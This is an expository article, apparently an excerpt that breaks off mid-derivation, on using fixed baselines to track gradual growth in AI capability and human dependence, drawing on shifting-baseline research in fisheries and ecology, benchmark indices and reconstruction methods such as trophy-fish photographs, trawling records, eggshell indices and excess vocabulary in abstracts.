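# Fixed reference points for tracking gradual growth in AI capability and dependence

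## What a fixed reference point is and why slow change escapes notice

A fixed reference point, or fixed baseline, is a record of how things stood on one chosen date, which people can compare with any later state. For artificial intelligence (AI), it might cover what the best models of a given month could do and how well people did the same work without them. The case for keeping one comes from fisheries science. In 1995 the biologist Daniel Pauly published a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, on why fisheries scientists had failed to grasp how many fish were gone.

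Pauly wrote the essay from what was already in his head, to fill a space left when another contributor let the journal down, as he recalled in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* (2017). It argues that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stocks it finds at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. Stocks fall during those careers, and the next generation takes the lower level as normal, so the baseline falls too. If each of four generations lost 30 percent of the fish it began with, about three quarters of the original stock would be gone, but nobody would have seen a loss of more than 30 percent.

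Pauly's favourite evidence was a story about a colleague's grandfather, who set nets for mackerel in the 1920s in the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden. He was annoyed when bluefin tuna got tangled in the nets, because nobody would buy tuna. The story shows that big tuna were once common enough there to be a nuisance, but fisheries scientists had no use for it because it didn't come from a survey. Pauly complained that his field treated such accounts of the past as mere anecdotes. Astronomers, he noted, use eclipses and star positions recorded in Sumerian and Chinese documents, and oceanographers had ways to bring early observations into their modern series.

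### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline stays at one date instead of advancing as time passes. Pauly later used one to reconstruct the world's fish catches. He started the series in 1950, when the industrial countries had just come out of a war and most others had not yet industrialised their fishing, and he told Oceana that any such choice is ultimately arbitrary. A fixed date can also be a bad baseline if it is too late. In the same interview, the environmental writer George Monbiot pointed to the North Sea, where managers measure recovery from 1970, after more than a century of mechanised fishing.

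Restoration goals for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the same sea, used a moving baseline. In 2012 the Joint Nature Conservation Committee, a British government adviser, based the goals on data from the previous ten years. A ten-year window moves forward every year, and this one left out two centuries of loss, according to *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*.

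When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-5 in August 2025, several prominent publications asked whether AI progress was stalling. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argued that these doubts arose because commentators were comparing GPT-5 with rival models a few months old, whereas they had compared its predecessor, GPT-4, with much older technology in March 2023. On a composite of leading benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare AI models), GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* argued that frequent releases, each a much smaller step, make progress feel slower than it is.

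The choice of baseline explains only part of the disappointment. OpenAI had promised too much, the launch went badly, and even Obsolete conceded that GPT-5 might be a relative slowdown. A moving baseline is also appropriate for some decisions. Someone deciding which model to pay for this month should compare it with this month's rivals. The comparison becomes misleading when people use it to judge long-run progress.

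The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, shows how far apart the two answers can be. In data from the research group Epoch AI dated 1 September 2026, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126 points, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162. Measured from the fixed baseline of GPT-4, the best score rose by 36 points. That rise took 17 steps from one record-holder to the next, averaging about 2 points each. Only two steps exceeded 3.2 points, both in late 2024, with the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro was 0.3 points, while the 90 percent interval for GPT-5 Pro's score runs from 149 to 152. An observer who compared each record only with the previous one could have honestly reported little change nearly every time.

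The baseline for acceptable risk may also move inside the companies that build AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) begins with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen erosion in the seals of its booster rockets for years, and each flight that returned safely despite the erosion made the next easier to approve. The paper argues that each generation of AI deployed without catastrophe similarly loosens what companies count as safe enough for the next. Its historical cases were chosen because they are exhaustively documented, and all of them are disasters. The paper acknowledges that such cases show how the drift works but not how often it ends badly.

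### Generational and personal amnesia

Shifting baseline syndrome is the gradual change, across generations, in what people accept as normal. It includes generational amnesia, in which newcomers do not know the conditions before their own experience began, and personal amnesia, in which people who lived through a change forget the earlier conditions and assume things were always as they are now.

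A survey in the Yorkshire village of Cherry Burton found signs of both generational and personal amnesia. Sarah Papworth and her colleagues asked 50 residents to name the three most common birds there in 2006 and twenty years earlier. The correct answers were wood pigeon, blackbird and starling for 2006, and wood pigeon, feral pigeon and starling for the earlier date. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) reported that young and old did equally well on the present, but older residents knew the past better, as generational amnesia predicts. Residents who thought nothing had changed were more likely to name the birds that are common now, which hints at personal amnesia. The sample was small, but *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies with mostly similar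 findings.

In AI, a generation can span a few months. It may consist of the staff a company hired, or the users who started, after a particular model came out. The best score on Epoch's index was 150 in the week of GPT-5's release. An engineer who started work that week and has forgotten nothing since would still have seen a rise of only 12 points by June 2026, a third of the 36 points seen by a colleague who had been there since GPT-4.

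A person's generation may matter as well. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) hypothesizes that older adults come to AI with a more settled distinction between persons and machines, while younger people, who grew up with talking software, need to adjust their views less. This conjecture about each group's starting point still needs testing.

The evidence from AI for personal amnesia is weaker. In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, wrote in June 2025 that after some initial shock most people were "pretty used to it", and that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". The blogger TheZvi disagreed in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, arguing that people have found ways to mostly ignore AI, and that they take the easy gains for granted and don't notice how much else it could do for them. Neither writer measured anything, and neither describes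 amnesia in the strict sense, since people can get used to a technology and still remember life before it. TheZvi's version is closer to change blindness, the failure to notice a change at all, which *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* also places under shifting baseline syndrome. The distinction matters because a record of the past may do little for people who aren't paying attention, even though it helps those who have forgotten.

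### What a record of AI has to hold on to

An AI model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. A model snapshot is one dated version whose weights no longer change. The same product name can cover several snapshots. For example, Epoch's index lists the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 separately, at 126 and 122 points, although the margins of error overlap.

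Model snapshots can become unavailable quickly. GPT-5 came out less than two and a half years after GPT-4, but when Epoch AI compared the two with GPT-3, it could not obtain results for the original March 2023 GPT-4 on three science and mathematics tests. It used the June 2023 snapshot for two of the tests and a model from April 2024 for the third. Epoch described the result as a loose lower bound on the true gain, which makes sense if the substitutes were better than the original. But the June snapshot scores lower than the March one on Epoch's own index, so for two of the tests even the direction of the error is uncertain.

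Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. On MMLU, a broad quiz of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44 percent and GPT-4 scored 86, a gain of 42 points. GPT-5 could have gained at most 14 more. A journalist who looks only at MMLU will therefore see a slowdown, because the maximum score guarantees one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with more room for improvement, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8 percent and GPT-5 solved 65 percent, by Obsolete's count. Researchers sensibly respond to saturation by moving to harder tests, but old models often have no scores on the new tests, so those tests can't show how far models have improved since then.

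The research organisation METR uses a measure with a wider range, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's estimates, mostly for programming tasks, were nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5.

### Capability and dependence

All of these figures concern what AI can do. How much people depend on it is a separate quantity, and either can change without the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that capability growth in general does not automatically give a model broader permissions or more influence in the world. Dependence can also deepen while the model stays the same, because more people hand it more of their work. Altman wrote in 2025 that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day,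 for increasingly important tasks.

Dependence is the loss of performance that would follow if AI were withdrawn, including any loss of skill since people adopted it. A little algebra shows why it needs a fixed baseline. Let A be performance today with AI and U₁ unaided performance today, that is, with AI switched off. Let U₀ be unaided performance on a fixed date before AI arrived. Then

dependence = A − U₁ = (A − U₀) + (U₀ − U₁)

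The first bracket is what AI has added and the second is what people have lost. For example, a clinic might have read 70 scans in 100 correctly before it bought an AI system, and now read 90 with the system but only 60 without it. It depends on AI for 30 correct readings, of which 20 are improvement and 10 make up for lost skill. If nobody recorded the original 70, the clinic would look the same as one whose staff had always read 60 correctly.

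*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. Some writers on AI risk extend the pattern to whole societies. In the accounts of "gradual disempowerment" that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises, people lose influence little by little as they pass decisions to AI, without any machine having to seize control.

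### Two differences from fish

A late baseline makes a change look small whether the quantity is falling, as fish stocks did, or rising, as AI capability is. But ecologists often use the baseline as a target for restoration, and hardly anyone wants to restore the AI of 2023. For capability, the baseline is only a point to measure from. Unaided skill, however, can decline as fish stocks did, so an old level of it may well be worth defending. We can also be less sure that the psychology of shifting baselines applies to gains than that the arithmetic does. Soga and Gaston note that baselines can in theory shift upward, but nearly all the studies they reviewed come from places where the environment was getting worse, and they call for research on improvement.

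The other difference is speed. Pauly's generations lasted whole careers, and the villagers of Cherry Burton had to think back twenty years. By METR's figures, which Obsolete cites, time horizons doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 and every few months in 2024 and 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The change is gradual only in the sense that each step is a small change from the one before, and an annual survey, though adequate for cod, would miss most of it. However, almost everyone who used the early models is still around to ask, and some of the models still run.

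Putting a fixed reference point to use for AI involves eight tasks, roughly in this order:

1. Test whether people's judgement really drifts, since a record matters less if memory serves.
2. Recover the baselines that nobody wrote down, from old documents and whatever else survives.
3. Design the record: choose its date, and settle the methods that must then stay constant.
4. Keep old model snapshots in running order, so that researchers can put new questions to them.
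5. Link tests across years, so that saturation does not cut the series into pieces.
6. Measure dependence, which means watching people work with AI switched off.
7. Set thresholds, levels at which an organisation has said in advance that it will act, and tie them to the fixed date so that they cannot creep upward with the models.
8. Present the results in a form that someone with the power to act will read.

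## How strong the evidence is that people forget earlier conditions

Ecologists have much better evidence that newcomers don't know how things used to be than that older people have forgotten. The word "amnesia" covers both, and the two are easy to confuse. The difference matters for AI because we can rely on users' recollections of the early models only if they remember them well. Otherwise, we need records made at the time.

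### Counting votes across 73 studies

The largest collection of evidence is the 2024 review by Soga and Gaston. They looked for studies that compared people of different ages or levels of experience, and checked whether older or more experienced people held higher baselines. The 73 studies they accepted came from 30 countries and contained 77 measures of perception. Some researchers asked people directly what they regarded as normal. Others asked how much the environment had changed, which is less direct and easier to misread. A 70-year-old fisher who reports a steeper decline than a 25-year-old has lived through more of it, so both may be right.

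The studies differed too much in design for a meta-analysis, which would have combined their effect sizes, so Soga and Gaston counted votes instead. Each measure got one vote for the direction of its result, whether or not the result was statistically significant. If a measure had several results, perhaps for different species, they classed it as unclear unless more than 70 percent of the results pointed the same way.

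Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 77 measures and younger people in 9, while 13 were unclear. The review's headline figure of 86 percent counts only the 64 measures with a clear direction, and the share of all 77 is 71 percent. Chance can't explain either figure. A fair coin tossed 64 times would come up heads 32 times on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so 55 heads would be almost six standard deviations above that average.

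A vote count shows how often an effect appears, not how large it is. It also gives a small, careless survey the same weight as a big, careful one, and the average study here scored 2 out of 5 for quality. The few studies that measured the size of the effect got widely different results. In Alaska, the share of people who thought their water had become worse and scarcer was over 70 percent lower among the young than among the old. In Italy, the youngest fishers named over 80 percent fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest. Other studies found almost no difference.

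Publication bias may have inflated the count. Older people held the higher baseline in 22 of 23 measures of the depletion of natural resources, mostly fish, compared with 24 of 42 measures of climate change. The idea began in fisheries research, where researchers often set out to find a difference between generations, so Soga and Gaston suspect that some who found none never published. Without the resource depletion category, older people still held the higher baseline in 33 of the remaining 54 measures, against 8 for the young. Researchers would have had to leave 46 contrary results unpublished for the full count to be even. That much bias is hard to believe, but a smaller amount could easily have made the effect look more consistent than it is.

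Another possibility is that older people remember the past as better than it was, which psychologists call a memory illusion. Ruling this out requires knowing what each place was like decades ago, and most of the studies had little such information. Soga and Gaston doubt that the illusion had much influence, because nearly all the places really were deteriorating. That is a good reason to think older people didn't invent the decline, though they could still have exaggerated it.

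The most serious limitation is that all 73 studies were cross-sectional, meaning they questioned people of different ages at a single point in time. If seventy-year-olds hold a higher baseline than thirty-year-olds, the population's baseline may be falling as younger people replace older ones. Or the two groups may differ for some lasting reason, such as their schooling or the time they spend outdoors, while the average stays the same. Only half the studies accounted for even one such factor. A single round of questions also cannot show directly that anyone has forgotten anything, because there is no record of what the same people thought earlier.

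### What it takes to show that someone has forgotten

Papworth and her colleagues, who ran the Cherry Burton bird survey, set two conditions in 2009 for inferring shifting baseline syndrome. First, the environment must have changed, because otherwise a difference between old and young may be nostalgia. Second, the changes people perceive must be consistent with biological records, because otherwise the difference may come from people who watch different places or who are wrong. If both conditions hold, a difference between generations' beliefs about the past is evidence of generational amnesia. Evidence of personal amnesia has to come from people who were present for the change but are mistaken about it.

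The villagers of Cherry Burton could meet these conditions because ornithologists had counted the birds. In Imperial College London's account of the survey, one of the researchers warned that time can warp individual and collective memories and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

The most striking numbers come from a survey of 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. On their best day of fishing, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large and valuable fish, as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers knew that large fish had ever been common, though people who had caught them were still alive.

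The 25-fold figure deserves some caution. Someone who has fished for fifty years has had more chances of an exceptional catch than someone who has fished for five, even if the stock never changes, and fishers may exaggerate their best catch. But the overall decline is well attested, and these biases don't easily explain why younger fishers are unaware of it. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* found a similar pattern at Arraial do Cabo, on the Brazilian coast. Among fishers who used beach seines, which are nets hauled in from the shore, 73 percent of the older ones recognised that one species of shark had been overfished, while beginners believed it was naturally rare there.

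These are cases of generational amnesia. The old fishers remembered earlier conditions well enough that researchers could use their memories to measure what younger fishers didn't know.

*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) compared what members of the British public believed about garden bird numbers, now and when they were 18, with long-running national counts. It found evidence of both generational and personal amnesia. It also found that the syndrome affected which declining species people thought most in need of conservation.

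Harbin, in north-eastern China, is a useful contrast because nature there first declined and then recovered. The number of fish species in its river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then rose to 64 by 2020. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* compared the answers of 1,018 people with official figures on fish, water quality and green space. People's age did not predict how much they knew about earlier conditions, but how long they had known the area did. The study's regression predicts that someone who came to know the area ten years later than a neighbour would get about a fifth fewer answers right about its earlier state. People with more education or an interest in nature also knew more, while those who got their information from state television knew less.

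Most respondents judged the changes correctly. Some who had been there during the decline said that conditions had only improved, which the study counts as personal amnesia. Nearly half of all respondents picked the wrong year for the start of a large wetland's restoration. So people do forget changes they have lived through, and they seem to be especially bad at dates, but such forgetting is less common than the usual talk of society's amnesia suggests.

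### Professionals with records

Pauly's original complaint was about fisheries scientists. Jones (2021), in *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, tested whether it also applies to the people who look after nature reserves in England.

The main comparison used 36 staff and volunteers in 18 pairs. Both members of each pair worked on the same reserve, but one had known it for an average of 26 years and the other for 7. Jones chose six bird species whose national numbers had changed greatly since the 1960s. Three had declined, including the nightingale, which fell by 93 percent, and three had increased, including the buzzard, which multiplied more than ninefold. Each person estimated how many pairs of each species lived on the reserve, how many it could hold if the staff managed it for that species alone, and what number would be a sensible target.

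Jones found no significant difference between the two colleagues' figures for the current number, the maximum or the target for any of the six species. If baselines had shifted, the colleagues should have agreed about current numbers but disagreed about the maximum, with the veteran giving a higher maximum for declining birds.

Eighteen pairs of people is a small sample, and Jones calculated how many would be needed to detect differences of the size observed. For the question about the maximum, the number ranged from 119 pairs for the buzzard to 850 for the blackcap. England has perhaps 250 reserves where such a pair could be found. Jones concluded that even if the syndrome existed among reserve managers, it would be too weak to matter in practice. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the calculation assumes the observed differences are accurate, and a small sample gives only a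 rough estimate of them. The question about the maximum is also an odd test of memory, because a newcomer who can judge a habitat could answer it well without knowing anything about the past.

Still, the result fits earlier work that Jones reviews. Muldrow and colleagues interviewed 54 coral reef experts in Florida and found that neither age nor diving experience affected their baselines. Only 17 percent of them preferred their own impressions to other data when making decisions. Cook and colleagues found that about 60 percent of conservation practitioners judged the present state of their vegetation accurately, and that experience made no difference.

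The most likely explanation is that these people had records. British ornithologists have counted birds by standard methods for decades, and anyone can look up the results. Colleagues on a reserve also train one another and set targets together. Both can give a newcomer a baseline from before their own career began. The study didn't compare reserves with good and bad records, so this explanation remains a conjecture, but it is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep a record of AI. Records only protect against forgetting what people thought worth recording, and one of the managers told Jones that "things that we think we will remember are never recorded."

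### Two billion tweets about the weather

Interviews can't easily show how quickly a baseline moves. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues estimated this from 2.18 billion tweets, posted by 12.8 million people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted a tweet as being about the weather if it contained a word from a set list, and checked 6,000 tweets by hand to see how well this worked. They measured how remarkable the weather was in a county each week by the number of weather tweets, adjusted for how many people there used Twitter.

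The team then set a fixed baseline, the average temperature from 1981 to 1990 for each county and week of the year, and expressed later temperatures as departures from it. Because some places and seasons had warmed since then and others had cooled, the team could compare people who were having the same weather after different recent histories. For example, the third week of March might be 3°C colder than it was in the 1980s in two counties, for the first time in one and for the fifth year running in the other. If people judged the weather against the 1980s, they would comment on it equally in both counties.

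They didn't. People commented more on unusually cold weather in the cold part of the year, but the effect wore off with repetition, and after more than five cold years in a row it had gone. By relating comment to each county's previous 15 years of temperatures, the team could estimate which years made up the baseline. They were the years from two to eight years back, with the most recent of these counting most. In symbols, the baseline for a given week in year y is

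B(y) = w₂T(y − 2) + w₃T(y − 3) + … + w₈T(y − 8)

where T is the temperature in that week of each earlier year and the weights w add up to 1. Comment on hot, humid weather faded even faster, but there was less data on it, so the team based the formula on the cold weeks.

People changed their expectations of the weather without becoming any more comfortable in it. To test whether they had adapted, for example by buying better coats or heating their homes more, the team scored the mood of all the tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme cold and humid heat still made those tweets gloomier after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperature.

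Moore and colleagues then applied their formula to 40 simulations of this century's climate under high emissions. The warming was very large when measured against a fixed baseline of 1981 to 2010, but barely above zero when measured against the moving baseline. With the moving baseline, the weather was cooler than people would have expected in about a quarter of years.

Of the studies mentioned here, the one by Moore and colleagues shows most clearly that a baseline can move within a few years, far faster than one generation replaces another. But it measured how much people tweeted about the weather, and someone who has stopped tweeting about cold Marches may still remember the mild ones well. It also followed counties rather than individuals, and it covered only average temperatures. Moore and colleagues suspect that floods, storms and wildfires are harder to get used to.

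### What carries over to AI

Generational amnesia should carry over to AI almost automatically, because it only requires that people arrive after the event. How much harm it does will depend on what records exist. A new employee at an AI company can look up GPT-4's score on a benchmark, much as a new warden can look up records of the nightingale, but it is harder to look up how long a piece of work took before anyone had an AI model to help with it.

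The speed of adjustment is more doubtful, because the tweets can't show whether the baseline shifts with repetition or with the passing of years. If it shifts with years, a window of two to eight years, counted back from December 2026, would run from late 2018 to late 2024 and include GPT-4, so people who have used AI since 2023 should still find today's models remarkable. If it shifts with repetition, it could move far faster for AI than for the weather. The third week of March comes once a year, so a baseline drawn from two to eight years ago includes only seven of them. People who use an AI model every working day reach seven encounters in a week and a half.

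AI capability is rising, so the ecological counterpart would be a place where nature is improving and younger people hold a higher baseline than older people. Soga and Gaston found that pattern in only 9 of 77 measures, and most of the 9 were not statistically significant. Very few of the studies took place where nature was improving, so this doesn't show that upward shifts are rare.

Jones did find one possible case. When the reserve managers ranked the six birds by priority, those with more experience placed the nuthatch higher, although its numbers have more than tripled since the 1960s. They may have remembered when it was scarce and trusted its recovery less than their younger colleagues did. Similarly, someone who has worked in AI for years might still find it striking that a model can write a working program, while a newcomer takes this for granted. But the finding comes from only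 one of the four birds for which Jones could run the analysis, and Jones had predicted the opposite.

### Judging by an outdated model

The survey in Harbin also found people who remembered the past but had an outdated picture of the present. Those who had lived in the old town before developers replaced it, or had often visited it, knew less than others about the new town's environment. Some of them no longer went there, including an 88-year-old retired engineer who had once worked in the town's pumping plant and saw no reason to return.

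This mistake is easy to make with AI because the technology changes every few months. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) looked for it in academic research. They found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested AI language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. Where they could, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the best model in each paper with the best model publicly available at the time of testing.

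The median paper tested a model that scored 10.45 points below the best one available, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. The top score has risen by roughly 11 points a year since GPT-4, so the median paper's model was nearly a year behind the best one when it was tested. Publication adds further delay, as does the time before anyone cites the result.

The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't report when the tests took place. Only 18.4 percent of those that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave a date, so they had to estimate it for most of the others. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report their dates may be more careful in choosing their models, in which case the gap for the whole literature lies somewhere between the two figures.

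Old models explain only part of the gap. Researchers often tested a small, cheap model when a stronger one from the same family was already out, and many of them surely knew this. The audit examined only papers, so it can't show that any author was mistaken about the state of AI. Gringras and Salahshoor also point out that a weak model's results may still hold for a strong one, since nobody has repeated the tests.

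By the audit's estimate, 52.5 percent of abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the models tested. A doctor who reads in such an abstract that AI fails at diagnosis cannot tell that the researchers used a cheap model with its reasoning switched off. Because the abstract is written in the present tense, the doctor can also mistake the finding for a current one when reading it two years later.

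Forgetting the past and misjudging the present can produce the same error about progress. Scores on Epoch's index rose 36 points from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. Someone who knows the current models well but remembers GPT-4 as 10 points better than it was will see a rise of only 26 points. So will someone who remembers GPT-4 accurately but underestimates current models by 10 points. A record of the past would correct the first person's error, but the second person needs to try a new model.

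Researchers can't tell these two people apart by asking only how much AI has improved. It would be better to ask the same people every six months which specific tasks the best models can do now and which the best models could do on a fixed date, say March 2023. Researchers could then check both answers against benchmark results or by running the old and new models. If people's answers about March 2023 rose from one round to the next, researchers would be observing personal amnesia directly, which none of Soga and Gaston's 73 studies could do. If those answers held steady while answers about the present fell behind what current models can do, the cause would be out-of-date information. Adding some newcomers at each round would show what they don't know about the earlier models.

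## Reconstructing a baseline that nobody recorded

Repeated surveys can track people's judgement from now on, but they can't recover what nobody measured at the time. Ecologists often fill this kind of gap with material that people kept for other reasons. Pauly urged fisheries scientists to take old anecdotes seriously, and others have since derived numbers from old photographs, port records and egg collections.

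Researchers reconstruct a missing baseline in four steps. They look for a trace of the past state, then correct it for changes in how hard people were fishing or looking and in who did the recording. They check the result against a second source, preferably one without the same faults, and state how far off the answer could be.

### Trophy fish on a board

When charter boats in Key West, Florida, returned from a day's fishing on the coral reefs, the passengers' biggest fish were displayed on a hanging board. Photographer Charles Anderson took pictures of these displays from 1956 to 1985. Scientific data on the reef fish begin only in 1979, so McClenachan (2009), in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, measured the fish in the photographs.

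McClenachan worked out the length of each fish by comparing it with the board in the print, having measured the real boards in 2007 and established that their size had not changed. She then converted length to weight using standard formulas for each species. The earliest photographs had dates on the back. She dated the later ones roughly by the name of the boat, because the company had changed boats around 1980. She also photographed the catch at the same docks in 2007, which brought the total to 1,275 fish.

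The average trophy fish shrank from 91.7 cm in the late 1950s to 42.4 cm in 2007, and from 19.9 kg to 2.3 kg. Most of the change came from a shift in species. Large groupers made up a quarter of the early trophies and two-thirds of their weight, whereas 72 percent of the 2007 trophies were small snappers. The start of this shift did not show in the average length, which barely changed between the late 1950s and 1965–1979. The groupers' share of the catch halved over that time, but other large fish replaced them. The price of a trip stayed between $40 and $48 in 2007 dollars, so by 2007 passengers were paying about the same for fish that weighed about a ninth as much.

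The boats fished reefs within about an hour of the dock, and the captain chose the spot, so the fishing grounds stayed much the same. But bans in the 1990s stopped Florida's boats from keeping two of the largest groupers, so we can't infer anything about the reef from their absence from the board in 2007. McClenachan repeated the analysis without the protected species and still found a significant decline.

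She also used measurements by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a US government agency, of all the fish landed from one of the boats. These fish averaged 33.1 cm, which confirms that the photographs show unusually large fish, but the measurements start in 1981 and so provide no check on the 1950s photographs. The main weakness is that the photographs show what people caught and chose to hang up, not how many fish lived on the reef. They also start late, because commercial crews had been catching groupers there since at least the 1880s.

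### A century of trawling

In 1885 a British government enquiry could not decide whether trawling had reduced fish stocks, because nobody had kept statistics. It recommended collecting them, and from 1889 officials recorded the fish landed at the major ports of England and Wales. Taken at face value, their figures show a boom, with annual landings of bottom-living fish more than tripling by 1937 despite a slump during the First World War.

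But the boats had changed. Steam trawlers replaced sail and diesel replaced steam, and each could catch more than the last. Thurstan, Brockington and Roberts (2010), in *The effects of 118 years of industrial fishing*, therefore divided the landings by the fleet's fishing power:

landings per unit of fishing power = L / (N × P)

Here L is the weight of fish landed in a year, N is the number of large trawlers and P is the catching power of a typical one. P is measured in smack units, where one unit is the catching power of one sailing trawler in the late 1880s.

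Landings per unit of fishing power fell 94 percent between 1889 and 2007, while uncorrected landings fell by only about three-quarters. In the 1890s total landings rose, but a calculation published in 1900 found that landings per unit of fishing power had dropped by about 39 percent in ten years.

The result depends heavily on P, which Thurstan and colleagues took from published estimates for a typical North Sea trawler fishing for cod, interpolating between the years those estimates covered. If the estimates for modern boats are too high, the decline is exaggerated. Two other series, one of landings per 100 hours of trawling and one from Scotland, follow nearly the same curve, but both use the same estimates of P, so they can't reveal an error in it.

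Direct estimates of fish stocks, available for the years after 1982, are a more independent check. By 2007, the stocks of seven important species had fallen by 42.6 percent, but landings per unit of power had fallen by only 5 percent. Thurstan and colleagues blame European politicians, who kept landings up by setting catch quotas above the levels scientists considered safe. If landings per unit of power had fallen as much as the stocks, the total decline would have been 96.7 percent instead of 94. Allowing for 50 percent more discarded fish since 1983 makes the decline smaller, but it is still over 91 percent. These are useful limits, though neither allows for an error in P.

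Unlike the Key West boats, the trawlers also moved, reaching new grounds in the Arctic and off West Africa between the wars, and their landings per unit of power rose. The series therefore shows how much the fleet caught for its power, rather than how many fish lived in any one sea. It also starts too late to record an unfished sea. The Independent described a later study of nineteenth-century testimony in which witnesses said they travelled further and bought extra equipment just to catch as much as before.

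### Eggshells in museum collections

In the 1960s the British biologist Derek Ratcliffe was investigating why peregrine falcons had become scarcer. He found in their nests that eggs sometimes broke before hatching, according to Patuxent Research Notes' *DDE and birds of prey*. To learn whether the shells had always been so fragile, he examined eggs in museums, some from around 1900.

A museum egg is an empty shell with a small hole in it, and Ratcliffe couldn't break it open to measure its thickness. Birds Outside My Window's *How Museums Saved The Peregrine Falcon* (2017) gives the formula he used instead:

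index = shell weight in milligrams / (length × breadth in millimetres)

The index works because a shell's weight is its area times its thickness times its density. For eggs of similar shape, area is proportional to length times breadth, so dividing the shell's weight by length times breadth gives a number proportional to thickness times density. Biologists later tested the index on eggs from captive falcons and found it generally reliable.

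Ratcliffe published his results in 1967 as *Decrease in Eggshell Weight in Certain Birds of Prey*. Eggshells in Britain began to thin in 1947, soon after the insecticide DDT came into general use. Insecticides related to dieldrin also harmed birds of prey, but farmers used them only from about 1955, so they could have made the thinning worse but could not have started it.

A date alone can't prove a cause, since much else changed in Britain after the war, so the proof had to come from other evidence. Shells had lost the most weight in the parts of Britain where birds carried the most contamination. Captive kestrels that ate DDE, the substance DDT breaks down into, laid thinner-shelled eggs, and the relation between DDE and thinning was the same in wild kestrels. The museum record's sampling is weak because collectors did not choose nests at random, and shells vary so much within a single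 clutch that one egg is a poor guide to the rest.

### Excess vocabulary

AI has left traces of this kind in scientific writing. Nobody counted how many researchers used AI models to draft or edit their papers after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and many authors still don't disclose it. But the models overuse certain words. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) used those words to estimate AI use in 15.1 million abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. The idea came from studies of excess deaths during the Covid pandemic, which compare actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

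For each word, they calculated p, the share of a year's abstracts that contain it. They then projected the share to expect in 2024 had AI not arrived:

q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

The formula estimates q, the share of 2024 abstracts expected to contain a word without AI, from the word's shares in 2021 and 2022. It leaves out 2023 because AI might already have affected that year. If a word rose from 10 percent of abstracts in 2021 to 11 percent in 2022, the formula adds two more years of the same growth, so q is 13 percent. If the word was becoming rarer, the formula cautiously holds it at its 2022 level, which makes any excess smaller. The excess is δ = p₂₀₂₄ − q, where p₂₀₂₄ is the word's actual share in 2024. For "potential" it was 5.2 percentage points, so if AI caused the rise, at least 5.2 percent of 2024 abstracts were processed by an AI model.

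Some journals had begun adding phrases such as "How to cite this article" to their abstracts. A phrase that first appears in a particular year looks just like a change in authors' word choice, so Kobak and colleagues removed such text from 286,744 abstracts.

They also ran the calculation on earlier years to see whether vocabulary always changes this much. From 2013 to 2019, no word had an excess of more than 1 percentage point. The pandemic produced 190 excess words in 2021, nearly all related to subject matter, such as "lockdown". In 2024 there were 454, nearly all stylistic. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected.

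Counting a single word misses every AI-assisted abstract that doesn't contain it, so Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts with at least one word from a set. They found an excess of 13.6 percentage points with a set of 291 rarer words, and 13.4 with a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "notably". They averaged the two to get a lower bound of 13.5 percent on the share of 2024 abstracts that were AI-assisted, equivalent to about 200,000 papers a year.

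### From a lower bound to an estimate

A little more algebra shows how far below the truth that figure may lie. Let β be the share of abstracts that AI helped to write, and m the share of those abstracts that contain a marker word. The overall share is then a mixture of the two kinds of abstract:

p = (1 − β)q + βm, so β = (p − q) / (m − q)
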